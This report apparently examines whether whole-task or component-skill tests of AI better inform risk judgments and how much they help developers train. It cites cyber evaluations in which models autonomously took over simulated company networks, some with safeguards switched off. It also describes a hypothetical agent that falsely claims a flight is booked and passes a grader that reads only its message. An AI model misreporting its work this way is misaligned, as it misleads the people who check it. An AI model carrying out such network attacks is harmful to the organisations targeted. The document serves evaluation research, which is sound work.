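# Testing AI on whole consequential tasks or on component skills: which informs risk judgments, and which helps developers train

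## Two kinds of test and the decision a funder faces

Governments, charities and AI companies test AI systems to find out what they can do. A component-skill test measures one ability on its own, such as answering an exam question or solving a single security puzzle. A whole-task test requires the system, or a person using it, to carry out a real job from its start to the result that matters. The choice between them matters most to people who want to learn how dangerous or economically powerful AI has become without making it more capable. Developers can train on tests, so a test meant to warn of a danger may also bring that danger closer. Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, favoured whole tasks in a 2023 call for proposals. A related claim is that component-skill tests mainly give developers something to optimise.

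The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran both kinds of test on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and published the results in April 2026 as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The component-skill tests were capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The whole-task test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

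Someone judging the risk of real attacks will read those two results differently. The 73% shows that the model can usually break a single flawed system when a person points it at one. The 3 in 10 shows that it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network with nobody guiding the attack, which is much closer to harm. AISI cautioned that even expert puzzles test skills in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

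### The same parts serve for testing and for training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems. Early benchmarks for language models mostly scored answers to questions. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can take many steps towards a goal. A surrounding program carries out each action the model picks and returns the result to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software engineers, points out that a score on such a test measures the model and the surrounding program together.

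Every test also needs a grader, which is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has a simple one. The agent edits the code of a popular open-source Python project to fix a problem that someone reported. The grader then runs the project's own automatic checks, and the attempt passes only if the checks that used to fail now succeed and no others have started to fail.

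In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process adjusts the model towards the high-scoring attempts. The software setting, the tasks and the grader together make up a training environment. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around the trade in such environments for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a code repository with a bug. The model gets tools to read, edit and run the code, and the grader checks whether the tests pass, so the environment has the same parts as a SWE-bench task.

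Reinforcement learning uses the score to change the model, whereas a test only records it. Barber and Denain describe another use, supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model to imitate records of successful attempts. An employee of one company that builds environments told them that it gets perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for reinforcement learning as for benchmarking.

A developer can also gain from a test without training on any of it. Anthropic's guide recommends that tests of new abilities start with a low pass rate (the share of attempts that succeed), because this gives a team "a hill to climb". The team changes its agent, runs the test again and keeps whatever raised the score. A funder who worries only about developers copying the tasks into training will overlook this use of the test.

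Sharing parts also complicates measurement. A model can score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out if its training data contains test tasks or their solutions, a problem called contamination. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) states that most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination. Test builders can guard against it with held-out tasks, which they keep private so that developers cannot train on them.

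### "Whole" is a matter of degree

No test reproduces a dangerous job completely, partly because testers cannot let a model commit the crime. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Filan interviews the founder of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Barnes starts with a scenario in which something very bad happens, works out what the model would have to do in it, and turns those activities into tasks that testers can run repeatedly. The most realistic version might take a model several weeks and tens of thousands of dollars of computing. METR then works towards shorter and cheaper tasks, and ideally towards a set of questions about single decisions, such as whether a given next step is the right one. Whole tasks and component skills are thus two ends of a range, and most tests fall somewhere between them.

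Where a test falls between a whole task and a component skill depends on how much of the job it covers, how realistic the setting is, and whether the grader checks the result that matters.

The first issue is coverage, or how much of an attack a test includes. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a collection of simulated networks, describes an attack that runs from finding exposed systems, through gaining a first foothold and searching the internal network, to compromising several machines. It argues that existing tests typically do not require an AI system to go through all of these steps. The Last Ones covers most of them, but AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. Broad coverage also has a drawback, because a model that fails early leaves the later steps untested. Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, another AISI simulation, which is about attacks on industrial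 equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure reveals little about its skill with the equipment.

A test with wide coverage can still have an unrealistically easy setting. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to conclude that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. AISI then made the setting harder. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. Some conditions still favoured the models: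 AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

Graders can pass an agent that failed its task or fail one that succeeded. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by saying the flight is booked. A grader that reads only that message will pass the agent, even if a check of the airline's database would find no reservation. On a real benchmark, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but was marked as having failed.

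Exam questions are still the standard form of biology testing. Of the eight tests used in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), five are multiple choice and only two call for agent-like work. At the other extreme, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned who could consult AI models and who had only the internet. The participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

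| Test | How much of the job | How real the setting | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology exam question | One piece of knowledge or judgement | Text only | Whether the choice matches the answer key |
| SWE-bench Verified issue | One repair, after someone else has found and described the fault | Real code and a real past problem, but no colleagues or users | Whether the project's tests pass, not whether its maintainers would accept the change |
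| The Last Ones | 32 steps from reconnaissance to takeover, with network access given | Simulated network without defenders | How far the attack got, up to control of the network |
| Laboratory trial | Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus | Real laboratory and materials, restricted hours, no outside help | Whether the cells, DNA and virus met criteria set in advance; the assessors did not know who had used AI |

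The four tests can't be ranked on a single scale. A SWE-bench issue has a more authentic setting than The Last Ones, because the code and the fault both come from a real project, but it covers a much smaller part of a job. A funder who reads "end-to-end" or "realistic" in a proposal should ask about each of the three properties separately. The grader deserves the most suspicion, because a test can cover an entire job in a faithful setting and still mislead if the grader accepts a report of success without checking that the task was done.

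### Two claims that can come apart

The case for funding whole-task tests and avoiding component-skill tests depends on two claims. The first, about information, is that whole-task tests better inform judgments about risk. The second, about acceleration, is that component-skill tests are better training targets. Acceleration here means progress in AI capability that comes sooner because someone built or published a test. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second, and either could be true in cybersecurity but false in biology or office work.

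Recent cybersecurity results illustrate what we would see if the information half were true. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on isolated challenges. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%. On evading detection, they scored 52% and 51%. On Zero Energy, however, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The comparison is loose, since two organisations ran the tests under different conditions. The network-attack challenges may also have become too easy to separate the models, but that would not explain the similar scores on evasion, where both models failed about half the time.

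Whole-task tests have their own weakness as evidence because they yield few data points. If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. For the price of one elaborate network, a funder could buy many puzzles and measure performance on them far more precisely. Whether that precision is more useful than a rough estimate of success at the attack depends on how well performance on the puzzles predicts it.

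The acceleration half depends on trainability, meaning how useful a test's tasks and grader would be to a developer for training. Whether a test covers a whole task does not settle how trainable it is. Nobody could run the laboratory trial inside a training process, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts and each attempt in the trial takes people days or weeks. A simulated network is also a whole-task test, but it is software, so a program can check whether the attacker has won and a developer can restart it as often as the budget allows. Even if component-skill tests are better training targets, whole-task tests could still be good ones, and a funder could easily miss this and assume that whole-task tests are safe.

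With each half either true or false, a funder could be in any of four situations.

If whole-task tests inform risk judgments better than component-skill tests and help developers less with training, the funder's decision is easy, and the only open question is whether whole-task tests are worth the extra cost.

If the information half is true and the acceleration half is false, the most informative tests are at least as useful to developers as the alternatives. The funder then has to weigh what a test would reveal against how much sooner dangerous systems might arrive. The decision would depend largely on whether the tasks and grader stay private, who may run the test, and whether developers would have built something equivalent anyway. SWE-bench later became a source of training environments, which is the reason to take this situation seriously.

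Component-skill tests might reveal as much about risk as whole-task tests, or more for the same money, while also being more useful for training. A funder could then pay for component-skill tests and withhold them from developers, or accept a less informative whole-task test to avoid helping developers train.

The preference for whole tasks is a mistake if exam questions and puzzles support judgments about risk equally well and help developers no more than whole tasks do. In that case, five months spent building a single network would be better spent writing puzzles.

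## Naming the decision the test should inform: the 2023 case for whole tasks

A test can reduce risk only if somebody acts differently because of its result. A developer might guard its models better, or a legislator might back a rule. In 2023 Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra explained whom they expected to act on tests of agents, and why they thought the benefit was worth some acceleration of AI development. Christiano then ran the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as an internal team, and Cotra largely drafted Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. They are married, as the call disclosed, so their views aren't independent. Cotra made Christiano's testing team ineligible for the grants.

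### Christiano's case for sharing what agents can do

Christiano wrote at the request of the testing team but spoke only for himself. He wanted testers to share tasks, results and frank accounts of what agents do well and badly. He also wanted them to share small improvements in agent design that they could not easily separate from the results. He believed this sharing would significantly lower the risk from powerful AI, even if it drew more money into the field.

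Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A developer deciding how well to protect a model from theft has to estimate how much harm a thief could do with it. Even a cautious developer can fail if it wrongly assumes its model cannot tell a test from the real world. He expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities, unless some dramatic incident came first. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent.

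Christiano put the harm from acceleration at a tenth to a fifth of the benefit, and called this a wild guess. He argued that developers already had a good feel for their models, so published results would mostly inform outsiders, and that enthusiasts were pushing so hard that more enthusiasm would add little. He also doubted that testers were needed to inspire good ideas. Within two months of the release of OpenAI's GPT-3, several people had independently found the technique of having a model write out its reasoning.

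Christiano also thought that accelerating AI now would slow progress later. If developers neglect agents, easy improvements accumulate, and a later surge of investment will make them quickly. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He valued a later day, when researchers can study powerful systems directly, at about two days now. On these guesses, the time gained later is worth exactly as much as the day lost now (0.5 × 2 = 1). If only a fifth of a day were gained, a later day would have to be worth five days now to break even. Christiano leaned towards thinking the acceleration was beneficial on balance, but he would have hesitated to speed up agents on purpose.

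Another reason was that Christiano considered agents an unusually safe form of AI. The agents of 2023 split a task into steps that a person could read and check. Oliver Habryka, who runs online forums for AI safety researchers, objected that this would not last. He expected the fastest progress to come from end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the final result and the model works out how to reach it. Christiano replied that such training would add little, and that the resulting models would still reason in steps people could follow.

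Developers took the route Habryka predicted, which created the trade in training environments that Barber and Denain described. This weakens the claim that faster progress in agents is safe, but it weakens Christiano's main reason for publication less. As another commenter pointed out, someone can doubt that faster agents are safe and still favour publication because the information is so valuable. Habryka himself thought sharing the information was good overall.

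The same commenter worried that developers would compete for the best score, and suggested publishing only the highest result on each task, without naming the model. The testing team replied that its first report had a similar effect, because it gave only the number of agents that completed each task. A funder can easily ask for this kind of reporting.

Christiano's argument applies to any test that corrects an underestimate, so it does not favour whole tasks over component skills. The reasons for preferring whole tasks are in the call.

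### What Open Philanthropy asked for

Open Philanthropy wanted tests that could help settle a dispute among experts about the effects of AI agents. Some expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years. Others thought narrow benchmarks and anecdotes made language models look more capable than they were, and expected modest effects on a few industries. The funder hoped better tests would bring the experts closer to agreement, and that policymakers could then match safety and security rules to the risk.

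The goal was to predict whether and when agents could have any of three large effects. They might replace or outperform people in professions that employ much of the workforce, cause destruction on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, or greatly speed up technological research, especially research on AI.

Existing benchmarks were little help with this, since even the few that tested agents mostly used games or small web tasks. Open Philanthropy cited a 2022 forecasting tournament about catastrophic risks, in which sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on question benchmarks. If both sides expect the same score, neither has a reason to change their mind when they see it.

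The call's first priority was construct validity, meaning how closely a score reflects the real-world property the tester wants to measure. A survey question about life satisfaction has poor construct validity if unhappy people say they are satisfied because it looks better. Open Philanthropy wanted to measure agents' likely impact on the world in the near future, so it favoured tasks from real professions, or from real crimes such as identity theft, with as few artificial elements as possible. It held games to a higher standard because sceptics and believers would draw different conclusions from the same result.

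The second priority was consequential tasks, meaning those that would have a large economic effect or cause serious harm if AI could complete them reliably. The AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed an ambitious example, which was to tell an AI system to make a million dollars. The funder set a much lower bar, asking that the hardest task take a typical expert in a common, well-paid profession at least a few hours. The Last Ones, at about 20 hours of human work, would easily meet it. But many tasks that meet this time requirement have no great consequences.

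The third was a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as agents improve. Scores on several benchmarks had jumped from below 10% to above 50%, which leaves little time to react. Open Philanthropy was unsure how to prevent such jumps, but suggested giving partial credit, counting how often a person had to help, or starting the agent on a half-finished job.

It also suggested adding easier tasks that copy parts of the hardest one. In a test of phishing, which means tricking someone into revealing a password, these could include researching the target, writing the email and cloning a login page. Each is close to a component-skill test, so the call allowed for testing component skills as long as they came from a consequential task and the agent also attempted that task.

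Open Philanthropy expected its three priorities to conflict with other qualities that test builders value. It was willing to fund tests that:

- took hours to run, or cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per task
- needed human labour and judgement to score
- gave different outcomes when the same agent repeated the same task
- had only ten or twenty tasks, where WebArena, a benchmark of web errands, has 812

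These sacrifices can make results less reliable. On a 20-task benchmark, one lucky success raises the score by five percentage points, and another team may struggle to reproduce a human grader's verdicts. There is also little experimental evidence on how to make such trade-offs. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a best-practice guide for test builders, leaves experimental validation of its advice to future work.

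The call excluded benchmarks that score a model's text answers to questions, projects whose main aim was to build a better agent, and randomised trials of people using AI. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would therefore have been ineligible, although it came far closer to real biological work than any exam. Such trials belonged in a companion call, which Open Philanthropy closed in May 2024 after granting $2 million. It closed the benchmark call that July after granting $25 million. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the companion call drew much less interest, probably because it is harder to think of good measures other than benchmarks.

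### A check against acting alone

Open Philanthropy acknowledged in the call that these tests might accelerate dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were greater. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already warned that testing for dangerous abilities could spread them or speed up their development, and urged caution in sharing results.

A funder who misjudges whether a project is harmful can do harm even if almost everyone else would have judged it correctly. Suppose ten funders can each launch a harmful project alone, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Cotra ran a survey to check whether most informed people would want to stop the project.

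She emailed 47 relatively senior people who had spent years working full-time on existential risk from AI, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. She told them she expected the work "to shorten timelines to superhuman AI", meaning that such AI would arrive sooner. She thought two benefits outweighed that harm. The tests could convince people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and they would make it possible to require precautions once AI reached a given level of ability.

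Thirty people replied. Eleven were positive, 14 leaned positive, four had no idea, one leaned negative and none was firmly negative. Cotra published the results on 10 November 2023.

The survey is good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not acting against the consensus of this group. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, 25 of 47 would still have been in favour. But support was less wholehearted than the totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 respondents described their first instinct as torn. Cotra chose the recipients and tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and pessimists, but all of them worked on the same problem, and Christiano was one of the respondents. She asked them to ignore opportunity cost, so a positive answer meant only that the project was better than nothing. The survey could not measure acceleration because the tests did not yet exist.

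Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was among the four with no idea. He feared tests would miss the real issues and give false reassurance. Even if they worked, he saw no workable plan for responding when they revealed dangerous abilities. He would have preferred immediate efforts to limit AI capabilities, and thought tests might help set and enforce those limits.

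Habryka leaned positive but had a reservation about how the money would be spent. Spending $5 million to train an advanced model on many game environments seemed bad to him, but he thought training runs costing under about $1 million were probably good on balance. Funders can address that reservation by limiting what a grant may buy, but they can do much less about Soares's, because a better test does not create a plan for responding to the results.

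### What has to be true for a score to change a decision

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will soon enable serious attacks, and would act if that chance reached 30%. A model then gets a high score on a test. If that score is four times as likely when AI will soon enable such attacks as when it won't, the regulator's estimate should rise to about 17%, which is too low to prompt action. If it is ten times as likely, the estimate should rise to about 34%, and the regulator should act.

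Better construct validity makes a high score stronger evidence that a model is dangerous, because fewer harmless models can achieve one. But the regulator must also see the result in time, trust it and have a response ready.

Benchmark scores helped persuade Cotra to expect powerful AI sooner. When Open Philanthropy made the grants, she expected agents to come close to the maximum score on the new benchmarks during 2026. About a year later, they were progressing almost twice as fast as she had expected and could already do self-contained programming tasks that take human experts several hours. Scores were only part of her evidence. Friends told her that agents were doing useful work for them, but the assistants she had expected to book flights and do shopping had not appeared. She was already funding work on AI risk, so her reaction is weak evidence of how a sceptical official would respond.

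In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that experts in the wider dispute still disagreed significantly and that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that she was pretty happy with the $25 million programme, but doubted that benchmarks alone would lead anyone to sound the alarm. Each time models master a set of tests, researchers write a harder one. Even perfect scores on the benchmarks of the time would not have convinced her that a model could take over the world. She wanted to see whether AI companies were making discoveries faster, which she considered a very clear signal but a very late one.

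A score can also influence people the test's builders never had in mind. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, an essay by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that METR's best-known graph probably drew more money into AI. The graph tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In January 2026, two investors at the venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's data and wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of agents on long tasks. The graph could attract investment even if no developer trained on METR's tasks.

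The evidence for this is thin, since investors may cite a graph to support investments they would have made anyway. The essay also concedes that the graph seems to inform governments. But it exposes a weakness in Christiano's argument that publication was safer because it mostly informs outsiders. Many investors are outsiders, and a test realistic enough to persuade a sceptical official may persuade them too. Christiano could still answer that investment was already running into diminishing returns, but that was a judgment about 2023, and a funder would have to reassess it for each new test.

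A participant in the online discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* suggested finding out whether a test result would matter by asking politicians and their staff which hypothetical result would change their minds. Another participant doubted that they could predict their own reactions well. The discussion also covered rules that would take effect only if a test result crossed a threshold. An official who thinks AI is overrated could support such a rule now, expecting that it will never apply.

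### Who claimed that whole tasks are harder to train on

Open Philanthropy did not claim in its call that whole-task tests are less useful for training. It gave up cheap runs and objective scoring because they conflicted with its three priorities. Both properties also help with reinforcement learning, but Open Philanthropy did not present their loss as a safeguard. Cotra expected the project to accelerate AI, and Christiano argued only that the acceleration was worth accepting.

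Another possible drawback of testing agents is that making them perform well can advance the technology. Every project under the call had to report results from at least one working agent. *The case for evaluating model behaviors* says of capability tests in general that getting the most out of a model involves building agent software that directly improves what it can do. Exam questions need much less of this work. In *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, a critic of the programme objected that at least two recipients were themselves developing agents.

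The closest thing to the missing claim is a second-hand argument in the *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain* discussion. A participant recalled someone arguing that a particular benchmark was good for measuring an ability but of limited use for training it, because the tasks covered only a small part of the field. If narrow coverage makes a test less useful for training, that would favour component-skill tests. Another participant thought the concern was overstated, because developers did not need more benchmarks to find where their models could improve.

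Jonathan Uesato, an AI researcher who answered Cotra's survey, distinguished instead between tests of dangerous abilities and tests of general real-world usefulness. Uesato was positive about both but more confident about the dangerous-ability tests, because they were less directly tied to advancing AI overall. A funder who agrees would worry more about advancing AI through a whole-task test of office work than through one of virology.

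## Deciding whether tests of the parts can stand in for the whole

The simplest way to forecast success at a whole job from component-skill scores is to multiply them. If a job has n steps and an agent completes each with probability p, independently of the others, the agent completes the whole job with probability pⁿ.

An agent that completes each step of a 20-step job 95% of the time finishes the whole job about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find the job length at which success falls to a chosen level. An agent has an even chance of finishing a job of about 14 steps at 95% per step, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Progress on a component-skill test can therefore seem to level off just when the length of job an agent can finish is growing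 fastest.

Small measurement errors also matter more when success rates are close to 100%. If a model solves 97 of 100 puzzles, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 99%. Over 20 steps, those rates give overall success rates of 19% and 82%. That range is no narrower than the one you would get from three successes in ten attempts at the whole job, so a hundred puzzles may not give the precision a funder expected.

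Retries can change the forecast greatly. An agent that passes each step 80% of the time would finish only about 1% of 20-step jobs without retries. With three tries at each step, its chance of passing a step rises to 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and its chance of finishing the job to about 85%. But this holds only if the agent notices when a try has failed, the failure doesn't ruin the job (as a clumsy break-in might by setting off an alarm), and the tries are independent. An 80% average could mean that the agent passes every step four times in five, or that it always passes 80% of the steps and never passes the rest, in which case retries don't help. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, a mean pass rate does not show how success varies across tasks.

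### Where multiplication goes wrong

Steps in real work affect one another. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, with about three bugs per chain. The models fixed 58.9% of bugs when the code already contained correct fixes for the earlier ones, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier edits. The later bugs were not harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5's success rose from 61% on the first bug to 76% on the third when it started from correct code. When it worked on its own, its success fell from 63% to 28%. Where the researchers could trace a later failure to a single file, the agent had usually changed too little the first time.

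Yet success on complete chains barely fell, from 20% to 17%. Multiplying the 58.9% rate over an average chain predicts 20%, close to the actual result, while multiplying the 36.5% rate predicts only 5%. The likely reason is that after an agent fails to fix one bug, it tends to fail on the next ones too. These later failures lower the average per bug but not the number of completed chains, because the chain had already failed. Success on the whole chain depends on how often the agent passes a step when the earlier steps have gone well, and in this case tests from a clean start estimated that rate quite accurately. However, the chains were short, and the researchers kept only those in which another model had solved more than half of the bugs from a clean start.

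The gap is wider on longer projects. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divided the history of seven software projects into 98 pieces of work. Models scored above 80% on isolated pieces, but the best score was 38% when they had to develop a project continuously. Agents kept adding features successfully but also broke old ones, and errors accumulated faster than the agents could repair them. Multiplying the scores on individual pieces would predict some of this drop, so the drop does not measure how wrong that formula is. The models tested are also several generations old.

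Models can become less accurate as a task gets longer, even when the task is very simple. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to look up one word at a time and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best model in this experiment fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this effect, and one of them, GPT-5, could complete more than 2,100 steps.

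A fault can also lie in the handover between two steps. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) describes a robot that had to walk through a door and then go to an object. Based on its success rate at each step alone, it should have managed both 89% of the time, but it managed 71%. The robot sometimes came through the door facing the wrong way and could not see the object, a problem that testing each step separately would not have found.

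Tests of component skills can also easily leave out planning. Sinha and colleagues deliberately gave models the plan, because they wanted to measure only how well models carried it out. Most designers of component-skill tests do the same unintentionally. The designer of a security puzzle has already chosen the target and knows that it has a flaw. An attacker has to decide where to look and when to give up, and adding more puzzles would not measure the ability to make those decisions.

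Multiplication can also underestimate success on the whole task, because agents recover from mistakes or find another route. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by Toby Ord, argued that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work roughly explained METR's results. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk falls as a task goes on.

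If an agent completes tasks of a certain length half the time, a constant risk implies a 6% success rate on tasks four times as long, while Hamilton's curve, with its typical value for AI agents, implies about 20%. For tasks a tenth as long, the rates are 93% and 84%. Another curve fits the data about as well but predicts very different success rates for very short and very long tasks. Tests of short tasks alone therefore provide little basis for a precise forecast about long ones.

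### What a pass or a failure can establish

A job cannot succeed more often than its least reliable necessary step, however the steps affect one another. If an agent completes a necessary step in 2% of attempts, it can complete the whole job in at most 2%. A cheap test of one step can therefore be good evidence against a danger, provided the step is necessary and the testers gave the agent suitable tools and enough time. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker with a 2% chance each time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

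Passing tests of every part is only a weak guarantee that an agent can do the whole job. If nothing is known about how the steps affect one another, the guaranteed success rate is 100% minus the sum of the steps' failure rates. Twenty steps at 99% each guarantee at least 80%, but twenty steps at 95% guarantee nothing, because the agent could fail one step in every attempt, with the failures spread evenly across the twenty, and never finish the job. Even the 80% guarantee holds only if the agent does as well on each step inside the job as it did in isolation, and if the list of steps is complete. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on isolated network attacks but never took over Zero Energy.

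Failing the whole job is ambiguous in a different way, because a score of zero does not show how close the agent is to succeeding. An agent that passes each of 20 steps 80% of the time will finish about one job in 90, while one that passes each step half the time will finish about one in a million. Both would probably score zero in ten attempts. But if the stronger agent improved to 95% per step, it would finish more than a third of its jobs, and its earlier score would have given no warning of that change.

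This problem is worse when there are few attempts. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Even many runs can mislead. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports a simulation with no successes in 256 runs, although each run had a 1 in 70 chance of success. The probability of that result was only about 2.5%.

### Estimating success that is too rare to observe

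Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ways around this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). If an agent never completed a task, they divided the task into milestones. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed all the earlier ones, measured how often it reached the next, and multiplied the rates.

*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods*, a 2024 post, illustrates the gain from testing milestones separately with a task that has two. If the agent has a 1 in 20 chance of passing each milestone, it has a 1 in 400 chance of completing the task. In 100 attempts at the whole task, about 95 would stop at the first milestone and probably none would succeed. Running each milestone 100 times takes about the same resources and estimates the task's success rate with roughly a tenth of the variance.

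When the agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert help it. At each step the model proposed several possible next actions, which the testers ranked by how likely the model was to produce them. The expert then chose the first one that seemed to make progress. The further down the list that action was, the more help the expert had given. The method converts a choice ranked i into a probability of 1/(i × (i + 1)), so the top-ranked action counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate of the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

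The scale is flawed because even a step that the agent would always get right counts as 1/2. For a task with ten such steps, the estimated chance of success would be below one in a thousand, even if the agent never fails the task.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for the true success rate to be measured. They chose programming, logic and mathematics tasks in which each step depended on the one before, and ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times.

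The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, with the true success rate falling outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval on just one task. But anyone worried about harm cares whether the agent gets the result, whatever route it takes. When the researchers graded only the final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven of the ten tasks, and the milestone estimate was too low on all ten. Estimates based on expert hints were further from the true rate than milestone estimates on nine of the ten tasks. The table shows five of the ten, and its last row is the one task where the hint-based estimate was not further off.

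| Task | True success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Expert-hint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly double a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon gas | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Write a program and reuse its output | 76% | 67% | 14% |
| Modify a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The milestone method missed successes when agents took an unexpected route. One agent worked in marathons per hour where the researchers had expected kilometres per hour. Others could guess an intermediate answer or do the work without submitting it. Such differences matter more in open-ended work, which includes much of what a risk assessor worries about, than in a task such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, where an agent must download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address.

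An underestimate is the more dangerous error in a safety test, so these results are a good reason not to rely on either method alone. They are less informative about very rare successes, which Phuong and colleagues designed the methods for, because only one of the ten tasks had a true success rate below 20%. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also long out of date, although the problem of alternative routes does not depend on the model.

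Starting from a prepared state can also cause an overestimate, because that state may be tidier than any the agent would have produced itself. This happened with Deng and colleagues' isolated software tasks. A tester therefore cannot safely treat a milestone estimate as an upper or lower limit without knowing which error is larger.

Two proposals from 2026 address parts of this problem. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what follows if an agent fails every run at every milestone. It reanalyses a task on which two of Google's early Gemini models had failed ten runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had concluded that the chance of completing the task in a single trial was below 1 in 2,700.

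That bound offers limited reassurance because an attacker can try repeatedly. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before the records no longer supported a 1% limit on its chance of finishing. They found that it could make 185 attempts if every failure sent it back to the beginning, but only ten if it kept its progress. An intruder who keeps a foothold in a network is closer to the second case, so 40 failed runs would provide little evidence about a persistent attack. The calculation also assumes that there is no other route and that the agent does no better in real use than from the prepared states.

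In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose testing the same agent on both the parts and the whole task, then comparing the results. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, multiplying those rates predicts that it will make all four 41% of the time. If it does so only 10% of the time, the component scores have overstated its ability fourfold. A result above 41% would suggest that the agent recovers from mistakes or finds other routes. The comparison does not explain why the predicted and actual rates differ, and it is not very informative when both are close to zero. Peng and colleagues also found no published study that carried out their full procedure. Still, a funder already paying for a whole-task test could add the comparison at little extra cost and learn whether to trust the component scores.

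### Choosing which test to pay for

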